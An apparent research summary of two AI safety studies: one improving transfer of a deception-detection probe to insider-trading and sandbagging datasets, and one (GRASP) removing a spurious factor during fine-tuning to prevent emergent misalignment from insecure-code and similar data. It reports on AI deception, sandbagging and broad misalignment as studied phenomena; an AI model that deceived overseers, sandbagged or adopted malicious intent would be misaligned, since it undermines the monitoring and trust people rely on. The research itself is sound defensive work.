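Yoo and Skapars found that their role-play deception probe transferred much better when they limited it to a few well-chosen directions. Their original search for these directions used labels from the new setting, but they also tried searching without them. The original search chose from the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations (the directions along which the activations vary most), adding one at a time whichever most improved the probe's AUROC on the new dataset. It stopped after about 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. When they ran the search on the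 full datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 for insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging.

The same number of components, chosen by how much the activations varied along them, did far worse on both datasets. Yoo and Skapars then tried two rankings based on probe weights. Ranking the components by their weight in the role-play probe gave about the same transfer as the original probe, unsurprisingly, since you can't tell from the role-play data alone which predictive features will be stable.

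Ranking by a probe trained on the new dataset also failed to match the search. It worked well on the insider-trading reports, but its AUROC on sandbagging fell below 0.5. This may be because some components predict deception in both datasets but in opposite directions. Such a component would rank highly in the new dataset, but a probe fitted to the role-play data would give it the wrong sign. A useful component has to predict deception in the same direction in both datasets.

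Finally, they showed a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described what distinguished the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how well that distinction should generalise. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained the role-play probe only on those.

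The AUROC rose to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. On sandbagging it rose only to 0.662, closing 25%. The chosen components did better than both the 19 with the highest variance and the 81 that the judge rejected. A comparison with random sets of 19 would show how much of the improvement comes from using fewer directions.

The judge's assessment of which differences belong to deception in general added information that the role-play labels lacked. The result is promising because the method needs no data from the new setting. However, Yoo and Skapars didn't change the chosen components while the model was running, so the descriptions may not match what the components do.

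### Removing a correlate during fine-tuning

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes emergent misalignment to a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data between the task and a character. If all the examples of insecure code seem to come from someone with malicious intent, the model may learn the intent along with the code.

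An earlier comparison by Betley and colleagues supports this. When they kept the insecure code but changed the setting so that the code served an educational purpose, the broader misalignment did not appear. The code alone therefore can't have caused the misalignment.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find and remove such a factor without knowing what it is. They use LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by adding a simple update matrix to each of many weight matrices. Their analysis splits the training signal from each example into a part from the spurious factor and a part from the task, and makes three assumptions:

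- The spurious factor is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction for this factor, and only the size of the push varies.
- The task is complex. Its average push is spread over many directions of roughly equal size, as when insecure code includes many different kinds of vulnerability.
- The spurious factor is surprising. The model didn't expect it to accompany the task, so its push is much stronger than the task's.

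Under these assumptions, the strongest direction in the update should be the spurious one. Let s be the average strength of the spurious push, m the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. The overlap between the strongest direction and the spurious one, where 1 is a perfect match, is at least

1 − 2m/(s√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the task is a fifth as strong as the spurious factor and spread over 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9 with enough data. If they are equally strong and the task has four directions, the bound is 0, which guarantees nothing.

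The method, called GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and records the strongest direction in each update matrix. It then discards the updates and fine-tunes again, removing the component along that direction from every training gradient. The model keeps what it had already learned along the direction, but fine-tuning can add little to it. Deleting the direction from the activations would also remove any useful information it carried before fine-tuning.

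After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 59.1% of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were zero. After three passes through the data, the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version that found the direction from labelled answers reduced misalignment to 1.0% after one pass, but it rose to 9.8% after two.

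In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.5% to 0.6%, and the model followed the style of the training data as closely as before. A third experiment used right-leaning financial discussions from Reddit as training data. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

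The financial advice also scored higher with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning (0.99 versus 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 5). But the original model had scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the advice worse in both cases.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets in which they expected the assumptions to hold. In all three, the strongest direction was clearly stronger than the next. This supports the idea that one factor dominates, but it doesn't show that the factor is spurious. A simple and unusual intended task, such as answering every question in rhyme, might itself produce the strongest direction, and GRASP would then prevent the model from learning that task.

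They argue that the method correctly finds nothing when its assumptions fail, because the theoretical bound then gives no guarantee. But an update matrix always has a strongest direction, and the algorithm removes it whether or not the bound applies. They also suggest inspecting the direction first to judge whether what it represents is worth removing.
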